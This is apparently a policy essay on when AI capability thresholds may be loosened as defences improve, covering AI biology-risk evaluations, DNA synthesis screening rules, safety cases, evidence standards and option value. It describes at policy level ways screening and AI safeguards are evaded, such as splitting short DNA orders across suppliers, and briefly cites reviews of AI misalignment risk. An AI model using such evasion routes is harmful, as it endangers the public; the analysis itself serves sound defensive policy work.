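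Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in September, as did the company's assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of the November exercise. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce their plans without the model; the same estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model remains below the threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it and doubts that this method would warn of a sudden jump. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, also criticises the company's dependence on tests that need a lot of human labour.

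Safety depends on the filters around these models, which have had at least one long lapse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company downgraded its earlier verdict on the risk when it disclosed this.

Filters also obstruct useful work, including research on defences. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder scientists trying to combat disease. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85%. The aim was to block fewer harmless requests while still barring riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology. Developers can loosen safeguards in this way even if society's defences have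 not improved, provided the filters still catch dangerous requests. Another way, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is to let approved biomedical organisations use a less restricted version.

### Whether the danger decays

The evidence suggests that the danger of a biological capability can fall, but slowly and only if defences are built. Respirators, clean air, early detection and fast vaccines would all reduce what an attacker could achieve with the same AI help, and none of them requires a scientific breakthrough. But defences can lapse, as when smallpox immunity faded after vaccination stopped and the American respirator stockpile ran down after 2009. A regulator who raised a threshold because of such defences would have to lower it again if they lapsed.

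In late 2026, the two views lead to much the same policy. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, while rebuilding ventilation and vaccine capacity takes years, and the United States has been cutting some of its defences. So AI help with known pathogens is probably more dangerous now than when it first appeared, at least in the hands of people who already have some laboratory skill.

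The views would support different thresholds once governments had built the defences. Someone who thinks the danger never falls would keep the threshold unchanged, and scientists would go on losing useful help from AI for little gain in safety. Someone who expects the danger to fall slowly could relax the threshold for one type of threat at a time, probably starting with biological agents that don't spread between people and for which hospitals already have a treatment. They could relax it for contagious agents only once the defences were good enough to stop an outbreak from growing.

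## DNA synthesis screening: a threshold that was tightened

Laboratories can order custom DNA online. The companies that make it therefore control one of the materials a biological attacker might need, and many of them screen orders. In 2010, the US government advised them to look for dangerous sequences at least 200 bases (letters of the genetic code) long. A policy of November 2026 lowers that minimum to 50. The government tightened this threshold as DNA became far cheaper, whereas it had loosened its threshold for computers as they became cheaper.

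### How a company checks an order

To screen an order, a company checks both the sequence and the customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five manufacturers founded in 2009. Members compare each ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with a large public collection such as GenBank. They also translate the DNA into the protein it would produce and compare that with known proteins, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

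If the software finds a worrying match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, reject it, or accept it only after further checks on the customer. Every customer gives an institution, address and contact details, and the company checks the name against government lists. A customer who wants DNA from a controlled pathogen must also explain its intended use, and the company verifies the customer independently. A vaccine researcher can therefore buy a sequence that the company would not sell to someone it couldn't verify.

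The length threshold is the size of the *screening window*, the shortest stretch of DNA that the software must be able to recognise. With a window of 200 bases, the software checks bases 1 to 200 of an order, then 2 to 201, and so on to the end. An order of 120 bases is too short to be checked this way, but the software can check it if the window is lowered to 50.

In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-base piece of the smallpox genome, and the supplier delivered it to a house in London. The piece was harmless by itself, since the whole genome has about 185,000 bases. It was long enough to be covered by a 50-base screening window but not by a 200-base one. According to Epstein and colleagues, suppliers at the time reportedly did not screen pieces shorter than 100 bases because such short pieces produced too many false alarms.

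### From 200 bases to 50

The US health department's first draft guidance, in November 2009, covered only orders of at least 200 base pairs. Base pairs measure the length of double-stranded DNA, while single strands are measured in nucleotides. Some commenters thought the limit was too short. Others thought it was arbitrary, and the department agreed. Its final guidance, in October 2010, asked companies to screen double-stranded DNA orders of any length, but kept a 200-base-pair window for checking the sequences within them.

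The department left out oligonucleotides, which are short and usually single-stranded. It reasoned that building a pathogen from them was harder than building one from gene-length DNA, and that manufacturers would have much more trouble screening them. It promised to keep monitoring the technology and to review the guidance regularly.

A concerted review did not begin until 2018. That January, Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, entirely from synthetic DNA. Researchers had considered this infeasible for such a large virus. The review stalled later that year and resumed in 2020, when the department asked for comments. Commenters broadly supported a window of 40 to 50 base pairs and wanted the guidance to cover oligonucleotides. A 2022 draft proposed 50 base pairs, or 20 for orders of unusually large quantities. The final version, published in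 October 2023, set the window at 50 and extended the guidance to single-stranded DNA and RNA.

| US rule | Screening window | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | 200 base pairs | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | 50 nucleotides | Voluntary |
| 2024 White House framework | 200 nucleotides from April 2025, 50 from October 2026 | Condition of federal research funding |
| 2026 national policy | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal research funding, fully in force from October 2027 |

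The 2024 framework was the first federal rule to require screening, though it applied to buyers. Researchers with federal money could buy only from suppliers that declared they met its standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the planned date for the first stage and 13 October 2026 for the second. In the second stage, suppliers would also have had to look for short pieces that a customer could join into a dangerous sequence.

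Earlier American guidance had counted every sequence unique to a regulated organism. The final framework also changed this list, counting only those sequences known to contribute to the organism's toxicity or ability to cause disease. The second stage, with its shorter window, would have had a longer list than the first, because suppliers would also have had to try to screen for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms.

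On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports that the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline. The date for moving to 50 nucleotides had passed three weeks earlier, and the new policy takes full effect about a year after that date.

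The replacement is stricter in other ways. Suppliers vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify their screening systems and test them with simulated attacks. The health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). A researcher who buys from a supplier not on the list could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

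### Cheaper DNA and easier assembly

Three developments made the 200-base window less protective, the most obvious being the fall in price. Gene-length DNA cost roughly $10 a base around 2000, less than $1 by 2010 and less than 10 cents by the early 2020s. A 1,000-base sequence that once cost about $10,000 now costs under $100, so a buyer no longer needs a well-funded laboratory.

Scientists also became better at joining short pieces. Someone could build a sequence of 6,000 bases from 30 pieces of 200 bases, which takes 29 joins, or from 120 pieces of 50, which takes 119. If each join independently works 99% of the time, the first method succeeds 75% of the time and the second 30%. If each join works 99.9% of the time, the figures are 97% and 89%. Real assembly doesn't proceed one join at a time, but a rule that forces people to use short pieces is still a real obstacle when joining is unreliable,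 and becomes less of one as joining improves.

Staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on DNA screening, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that because of new assembly techniques, screening at the length of whole genes is no longer enough on its own. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt worries that even with the new threshold, someone could spread an order for many shorter fragments across several suppliers.

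The third development is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. Machines on sale in the early 2020s generally made strands of no more than about 200 bases. Screening with a 200-base window would have applied to almost none of their output, while a 50-base window covers most of what they can make.

The 2026 policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But according to 王, the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out that many machines are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

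All three developments allowed more people to obtain a dangerous sequence, while vaccines, air filtration and the other defences against an outbreak did not improve comparably. DNA synthesis therefore resembles the poorly defended case in the three-term model, and its falling price was a reason to tighten the threshold.

The government never made that comparison explicitly. Its review was meant to consider changes in the technology, the market and security threats, and Epstein and colleagues do not mention defences as part of its remit. Growing access gave the government a reason to lower the window, but better software had also made it more practical to screen short sequences. In 2010, officials turned down several stricter options because nobody could yet carry them out reliably. By 2024, companies could get capable screening software for free.

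Screening is also easier to tighten than an export control, because a screened customer with a legitimate purpose still gets the DNA, perhaps after a delay, while a buyer who is refused a licence does not get the computer. This is one reason manufacturers have supported mandatory rules, which would also stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

### Why shorter windows raise more false alarms

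The main drawback of a lower threshold is that short sequences are less distinctive. Even so, random sequences of 50 bases would almost never match exactly by chance. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50 possible sequences of that length, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Suppose a database held a billion dangerous stretches and the industry checked ten billion random windows a year. That would make 10^19 comparisons a year, and dividing by 1.3 × 10^30 gives about one expected exact match every 100 billion years.

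Screening software also looks for near matches, which are more common than exact ones. The table includes a deliberately loose rule that counts two sequences as a match even if up to a fifth of their bases differ.

| Invented case | 50 bases | 200 bases |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sequences | 1.3 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^120 |
| Exact matches by chance, per year | 8 × 10^-12 | 4 × 10^-102 |
| Matches by chance if a fifth of bases may differ, per year | About 5,000 | 10^-40 |
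| Chance that a relative differing at 2% of bases has an identical stretch | 36% | 1.8% |

Even 5,000 chance matches among ten billion windows would be a rate of only one in two million. The much bigger problem, described in the last row of the table, is that DNA in living things is not random, because related organisms inherited it from common ancestors. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a close relative that organic farmers spray on crops as an insecticide, and the smallpox virus is related to vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine.

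Suppose a harmless organism differs from a dangerous one at 2% of its bases, scattered at random. The chance that a stretch of 50 bases is identical in both is 0.98^50, or 36%. For 200 bases, it is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. If 1% of the ten billion windows came from such relatives, about 36 million would exactly match a dangerous organism with 50-base windows, and about 1.8 million with 200-base windows. In real genomes, the differences cluster, and genes for a cell's basic machinery can be nearly identical over much longer stretches.

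Under the "best match" rule in the American guidance, companies don't have to investigate all of these. They flag a stretch only if it resembles a regulated organism more closely than anything else. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework exempted a sequence identical to one found in an unregulated organism. The rule works well if the harmless relative's genome is already in the public database. It is less reliable for a newly discovered relative or a gene that a researcher has altered. In the example above, the two organisms differ on average at only one base in 50, or four in a stretch of 200, so a single alteration can change which of them is the closer match.

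A legal definition can have the same flaw as the software. In 2004, Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox without authorisation, and defined the virus as anything containing more than 85% of its gene sequence. Manufacturers worried that this definition might cover vaccinia, and that they could be helping to commit a serious felony by filling a vaccine researcher's order.

False alarms are expensive because an expert has to investigate them, and cheaper DNA leaves less money to pay the expert. A $50 review is a minor expense on a 300-base order that sells for $3,000, but at 8 cents a base the same order brings in $24. At that price, reviews cost an average of 50 cents an order, or about 2% of revenue, if one order in 100 needs one, and $5, or about 21%, if one in ten does. These figures are illustrative, but companies told the government in 2020 that screening had become a markedly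 larger share of their costs.

### How companies keep the alarms manageable

In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected list instead of having experts examine the closest matches in GenBank. The automatic check was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive, and the companies dropped the idea within months after critics said it was weaker than what many firms already did. Both companies then helped to found the IGSC, whose protocol kept the human review.

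The IGSC has since built a shared database of regulated pathogens, which its members use alongside public collections. Its 2017 protocol requires the database to be updated at least once a year. Because the database is shared, companies don't each have to decide which sequences are dangerous, although experts still have to interpret ambiguous matches.

SecureDNA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, aims to automate the whole screening process and minimise false alarms. Its software cuts each order into fragments, encrypts them, and compares them with encrypted fragments of potentially dangerous sequences. The encryption keeps the customer's design secret and prevents anyone from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The software is free, as is the open-source tool from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation launched in 2024. Small manufacturers can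 use the IBBIS tool without building their own system.

Governments can also reduce alarms by choosing the list carefully. The 2024 framework's definition for regulated organisms was narrower, so a gene that merely helps a dangerous bacterium digest sugar no longer had to trigger a review. But scientists don't know what every gene does, so a narrower list may omit one that matters. Customers can help by declaring in advance that an order contains a sequence of concern and sending evidence that their work is legitimate.

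AI-designed sequences have exposed gaps in screening software, which developers then patched. Monrad and colleagues expect that more capable AI agents will make further patches necessary.

Under the 2026 policy, NIST will maintain both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, which should make companies' decisions more consistent. But NTI notes that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy doubts the agency will get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

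### Who has to screen in December 2026

The American policy binds only people and organisations that take federal money for life sciences research. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Suppliers that want their business may find it simplest to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers can avoid the rule. An attacker needs only one such supplier, so the policy may stop far fewer than three-quarters of dangerous orders.

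Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would help close this gap, but neither had passed by mid-November. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In June, GEN (2026) published an *Open Letter*, signed by scientists, security experts and former White House officials, that also called for mandatory screening.

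Other governments have reached different stages:

- The UK published guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023, and compliance is voluntary.
- The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Lawmakers are still considering it, and Mehta and Hopkins expect them to adopt it in 2027.
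- New Zealand has a bill that would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.
- China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

American rules can still influence companies abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. If a rule covered the entire American market, foreign manufacturers selling there would have to screen those orders, and might then apply the same system to all their orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such a rule could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Uptake of screening remains uneven, however, and Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, find that many suppliers in low- and middle-income countries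 have no explicit duty to screen.

Gronvall's broader objection is that researchers can modify DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These other ways of modifying DNA limit what any screening window can achieve, but they aren't a reason to return to 200 bases, because blocking one route still helps if the remaining ones are harder.

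### How much lower the window can go

Monrad and colleagues are working on ways to screen even shorter fragments. Below some length, though, chance matches become too common to ignore. There are only about 1.1 × 10^12 possible sequences of 20 bases, so the 10^19 yearly comparisons in the earlier example would produce about nine million exact matches by chance. Laboratories also constantly order pieces of about this length for routine work, including the PCR tests that detect infections, and reviewing every match would cost far more than the DNA.

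If people could one day reliably assemble long sequences from pieces that short, a length threshold would catch little. Companies could still verify their customers and look for suspicious combinations of orders, and benchtop machines could still record what they make. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may eventually become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. They have already begun work on other points of control, including contract research organisations, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

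## What evidence would show that a capability is defended against

Anyone who wants to raise an AI capability threshold because defences have improved needs an assessment showing that a specific capability would no longer cause unacceptable harm if it were widely available. American officials published no such assessment of how well the country could withstand a hostile buyer when they loosened export controls on computers, or when they later tightened DNA screening. So far there is little evidence to draw on, and Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

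### A safety case for one capability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that a safety case covering every risk from a leading model did not seem feasible, and sketched one for hacking alone. A case for a defended capability can be narrower still, covering one ability, one type of attacker and one kind of harm.

Suppose the ability is building working attacks from published browser fixes, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's. A safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

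| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If anyone could download a model with this ability, losses in one country would stay below £20 million a year |
| Threat model | Criminals read each published fix and attack people who have not installed it |
| Defence relied on | Automatic updates |
| Coverage | 97% of the country's 40 million browsers update within a week |
| Tests against capable attackers | Professional testers, using the best available model without safeguards, fail to break into an updated browser |
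| Remaining risk | £6 million a year |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if coverage falls below 90% or a much stronger model becomes downloadable |

The remaining risk comes from the 1.2 million browsers (3%) that update late. If criminals successfully attack 1% of them each year and each victim loses £500, losses would total £6 million a year. If coverage fell to 90%, 4 million browsers would be out of date and annual losses would reach £20 million, so the case expires at that level of coverage.

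The tests matter even more than the coverage, because if criminals found a single attack that worked on updated browsers, it would work on all 38.8 million of them. If that attack reached 1% of them, at an average loss of £500 each, the losses would total £194 million, almost ten times the limit. That average also wouldn't reflect the harm if a hospital had to cancel operations, so hospitals would need a separate case.

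The case can't rely on a developer's refusals or filters, because an attacker with a downloaded model can remove them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also treats a developer's safeguards separately from society's defences. In its model, the safeguards raise the "evasion cost", the effort needed to get round them, while society's defences lower either the attacker's chance of success or the harm a successful attack does. For a widely available capability, the evasion cost is close to zero, so any reduction in risk has to come from society's defences.

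Anthropic already sets out some of its risk arguments in a similar form. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that its threat modelling is sufficient, and lists limitations, such as the possibility that abilities change suddenly with scale. Readers who reject one claim can trace which conclusions depend on it. Anthropic's own policy also requires a new report every three to six months. A case that a capability is defended against needs a similar deadline, because attackers adapt and defences decay.

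### Five kinds of evidence

Incident counts come closest to measuring the harm itself, and they work well for common crimes. If police record 10,000 cases of a fraud one year and 8,000 the next, the drop is too large to be chance, which would rarely change the count by more than about 260. But the count may have fallen because victims stopped reporting the fraud or criminals switched to a different one. Bernardi and colleagues add that AI's role in harm is often indirect and hard to trace, as it was in the breaches reported in Japan last autumn.

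A low incident count is especially hard to interpret while the capability is still restricted, because the restriction may be keeping the count low. Incident data are therefore most useful for capabilities that have already spread through open-weight models.

Coverage figures measure how many people or machines have a defence, but not whether it works. Almost every passenger at an American airport goes through security screening, but ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past the checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

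Exercises test whether organisations can work together under pressure. From January to August 2019, American federal and state agencies rehearsed their response to an imaginary flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. It revealed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over who was in charge, and both problems recurred during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Failure in an exercise is therefore good evidence of weakness, but success is less conclusive because the organisers choose the scenario and the participants know it is coming.

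Controlled trials can measure attack and defence together. Bernardi and colleagues suggest them, along with natural experiments, for judging possible adaptations. A trial for this purpose could compare attackers with and without AI, against both current defences and a copy of the defences that existed when the threshold was set. Suppose these were the attackers' success rates:

| Invented case | Without AI | With AI |
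|---|---|---|
| Defences of 2023 | 10% | 30% |
| Defences of 2026 | 4% | 8% |

The uplift from AI has fallen from 20 percentage points to 4. Attackers with AI also succeed less often now than unaided attackers did in 2023. That would be strong evidence for raising the threshold, unless AI had also brought in many more attackers. If the number of attackers had doubled, they would carry out 60% more successful attacks than unaided attackers did in 2023.

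Most existing trials, including those by Hong and colleagues with novices and by AISI on simulated networks, measure only how well attackers perform. Researchers also can't release a real pathogen to see whether a city contains it, and the testers they hire may be less skilled or patient than attackers working for a hostile state.

Expert forecasts can serve as evidence where testing is impossible. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if DNA screening were also mandatory and developers kept safeguards on closed models.

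Such forecasts at least show which defences experts consider most valuable. But they are hard to check against events, because even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, a decade would pass without such an epidemic 86% of the time.

### What a quiet record can rule out

Advocates of a looser threshold may point out that a capability has been available for years without a disaster. How much this proves depends on how many years have passed and how rare a disaster would have to be for society to accept the risk.

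Suppose disasters happen independently at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Years without an event | Upper bound on events per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.01 |

Ten years without an event can't rule out a rate of 0.3 events a year, or about one every three years, which would be intolerable for pandemics. Showing that the rate is below 1% a year would take 300 years without an event.

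The record for any recent AI ability is far shorter. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so six months without a disaster since then rule out only rates above about six disasters a year. The formula also assumes a constant rate. If an ability gets cheaper and more people obtain it, the early years are weak evidence about the later ones.

Counting more countries doesn't solve the problem. Ten countries that each go ten years without an event provide 100 country-years, which lowers the bound to 0.03 events per country per year, but that is still 0.3 events a year across all ten.

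A record without disasters is still some evidence. If disasters happened once a year on average, the chance of a decade without one would be about 1 in 22,000. Ten quiet years would therefore refute a prediction of one disaster a year, but not a prediction of one every 20 years.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. If 20 attempts to get past a defence all fail, the attacker's true chance of success could still be as high as 14%. About 300 failures in a row would lower that bound to 1%. Testers can make 300 attempts in a few weeks, so testing is a much faster way to learn than waiting.

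### Evidence for rare disasters

Aviation regulators face a similar problem. To confirm by observation alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight-hours, they would need three billion flight-hours without that failure. Engineers instead test components and add backups. If one system fails once in 10,000 hours and an independent backup fails once in 100,000, both should fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

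Defences against AI misuse can also come in layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Suppose DNA screening, outbreak detection and respirators each failed to stop 10% of biological attacks. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in one of every 1,000 attacks on average.

But attackers, unlike faulty aircraft parts, look for weaknesses in the defences. Someone who knows how to split a DNA order among several suppliers may also choose a germ that wastewater laboratories don't test for. If a careful attacker who can get past one layer can get past all three, the combined failure rate is 10%, a hundred times higher than if the layers failed independently. Testers should therefore plan an attack on the whole system, even if they can only rehearse parts of it.

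Some defences against rare attacks can be tested on common natural events. Flu returns every winter, so health agencies don't have to wait for an engineered germ to measure whether cleaner air and respirators slow the spread of a disease. In the 2020–21 season, when Americans were taking precautions against COVID-19, only about 0.2% of the samples clinical laboratories tested for flu were positive, a tiny fraction of the usual share. That is good evidence that society can stop a respiratory disease from spreading. It doesn't show that cleaner air and respirators would be enough without closing schools and offices, or that they would stop something more contagious than flu.

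### Three reasons for judging a model safe

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, because safeguards stop people from misusing that ability, or because society can absorb the misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly separates an "inability" case based on tests of what the model can do, a "control" case based on measures such as refusals, and "societal readiness", which includes using AI to strengthen society's defences.

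Only society's capacity to withstand misuse of a capability justifies raising the threshold for it. If a model lacks the capability, it is below the threshold and can be released without changing the threshold. If a model has the capability but also has strong safeguards, it has crossed the threshold and its developer has done what the threshold requires. Neither case shows that the capability itself has become less dangerous, because another company's model may have it without such safeguards.

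New evidence can also show that a capability was never as dangerous as regulators thought. That would justify raising the threshold too, since society could have absorbed the misuse all along.

A conclusion that risk is low often combines several reasons, such as limited abilities, safeguards and alignment training. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the review did not cover misuse. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from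 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

In its policy, Anthropic expects early arguments of this kind to "rely heavily on capability limitations". Such arguments are reasonable for a decision about the models of July 2026, but they may not hold for the next, more capable model. They also don't support raising the threshold for misuse. A regulator who read only that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low could easily mistake that for evidence that society had adapted.

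Low risk doesn't prove that a model is below a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automating AI research, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Safeguards are also a poor substitute for society's defences where a single answer could do great damage. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* acknowledges that its approach is hard to justify when an attacker needs only a few requests to cause major harm. A monitoring team may ban a user after ten suspicious requests, but that is too late if the user had the information they needed after the third. Some biological threats may be like this, and society's defences against them also take the longest to build.

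### Who has to prove it

The *International AI Safety Report* points out that makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software must show that their products stay within the regulator's risk limits. By analogy, anyone who wants a higher threshold should have to show that the defences work. Otherwise, each time a company wanted to sell a capability, the regulator would have to prove that it was still dangerous, often using evidence that only the company has.

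Critics of this arrangement can reply that nobody had to meet such a standard when the thresholds were set. Governments never showed that danger begins at their compute thresholds, and developers based their red lines on plausible scenarios. It seems unfair to impose a restriction because of a suspected danger and then demand proof before lifting it, particularly as those who lose most may be researchers and small firms that can't afford a large study.

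An AI company can test its model, but it has no right to inspect a hospital's network or a bank's fraud records. Governments will have to collect much of the evidence on defences, and could fund trials that small firms can't afford. This is a good argument for sharing the work. It is a weaker argument for reversing the burden of proof, so that a threshold is loosened unless someone shows that defences are inadequate, because a threshold loosened by mistake may be much harder to correct than one kept too long.

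### Who should judge

A company that would profit from a higher threshold shouldn't decide whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic's policy already sets conditions for some outside reviewers. For example, the reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The organisation's revenue and reputation also shouldn't depend entirely on further work from Anthropic and similar companies.

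METR's experience suggests that outside reviewers can publicly disagree with a developer. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

But reviewers depend on what the developer lets them see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that its release could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasoning.

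Reviewing society's defences would involve fewer trade secrets but more institutions. Specialists in AI evaluation know how to test a model, but they may not know whether a health agency could trace an outbreak or a power company could restart its grid. A review panel would need people who can judge this, and legal access to records from both the AI company and the defenders.

Governments are best placed to arrange independent review of the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes an arrangement for California's AI law in which companies disclose their evidence and government bodies verify it. However, governments have interests of their own, and the US government loosened its export controls on computers despite objections from the Government Accountability Office. An independent judge of AI thresholds would have more influence if a regulator had to answer its objections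 before loosening a threshold.

### Can the standard be too high?

Supporters of moving thresholds may suspect that requiring all this evidence is meant to keep thresholds from ever changing. No one can wait 300 years, trials can't include every attacker, and a sceptic can always imagine a route that testers missed. A regulator that demands certainty has in effect made the threshold permanent without admitting it. Defenders and scientists then go without useful tools, and governments may see less reason to pay for defences that will never lead to a looser threshold.

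The suspicion is justified if a regulator refuses to name any result that would persuade it, but much less so if it states in advance how much harm it will accept and which tests it will believe. In the browser example, the conditions were losses below £20 million, at least 90% coverage, and failed attacks by well-equipped testers. A government could gather such evidence in a year or two, and could do the same for many kinds of fraud, where thousands of cases a year would soon reveal a mistake.

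Evidence that society is defended against an engineered pandemic may remain inadequate for a long time, but lowering the standard of evidence wouldn't make an outbreak easier to contain. A government would have a much better case if it had reduced the spread of ordinary flu with cleaner air and respirators, and its health agencies had repeatedly detected unannounced test samples in wastewater, than if it could only point to ten years without an attack.

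## Mistakes that cannot be undone when a threshold is loosened

Even a regulator with good evidence can be wrong about society's defences. If it keeps a threshold too strict, people lose a year of useful access, and the regulator can relax the threshold next year. If it loosens a threshold too far and a developer publishes a model's weights, restoring the old threshold won't remove the copies that people have downloaded. Economists found in the 1970s that when a choice can't be undone, waiting can be better even if acting at once would, on average, do more good than harm.

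### Why waiting can be worth something

The idea comes from environmental policy. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect a decision to develop land. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts their example of a forest of virgin redwoods that the authorities can preserve or open to logging. Preserving the forest this year lets them log it next year, but logging it now leaves them no later choice. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed a similar choice about a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris.

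Preserving the forest keeps an option open, and the value of that option is called *option value*. The OECD calls it quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. It exists when costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics in two periods. Someone who waits learns the truth before the second period and then picks the better course. Someone who ignores the prospect of learning picks whichever course looks better on average. For a threshold, the difference is:

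option value = E[max(loosen, keep)] − max(E[loosen], E[keep])

E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, and "loosen" and "keep" are the values of loosening and keeping the threshold in the second period. The result is never negative, because a person who knows the truth can always do at least as well as one who is guessing. Fisher admits leaving this value out of earlier cost-benefit work, as "generations" of other analysts had.

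### A worked example

Suppose that loosening a threshold would bring 10 units of benefit a year for ten years. There is a 5% chance that society is undefended against the capability, in which case loosening would also cause a one-time loss of 1,000 units. A one-year study would determine whether society is defended. For simplicity, a benefit next year counts as much as one today.

| Choice | If defended (95%) | If undefended (5%) | Expected value |
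|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen now | 100 | −900 | 50 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then loosen | 90 | −910 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then loosen only if the study finds society defended | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |

Loosening now is worth 100 − 50 = 50, so a regulator who only compared expected benefits with expected harm would go ahead. But waiting for the study is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. The study adds 45.5 to the value of waiting (the option value), while the delay forfeits 10 in benefits. This fits the rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) that investors should make an irreversible investment only when they would lose more by deferring it than the information is worth.

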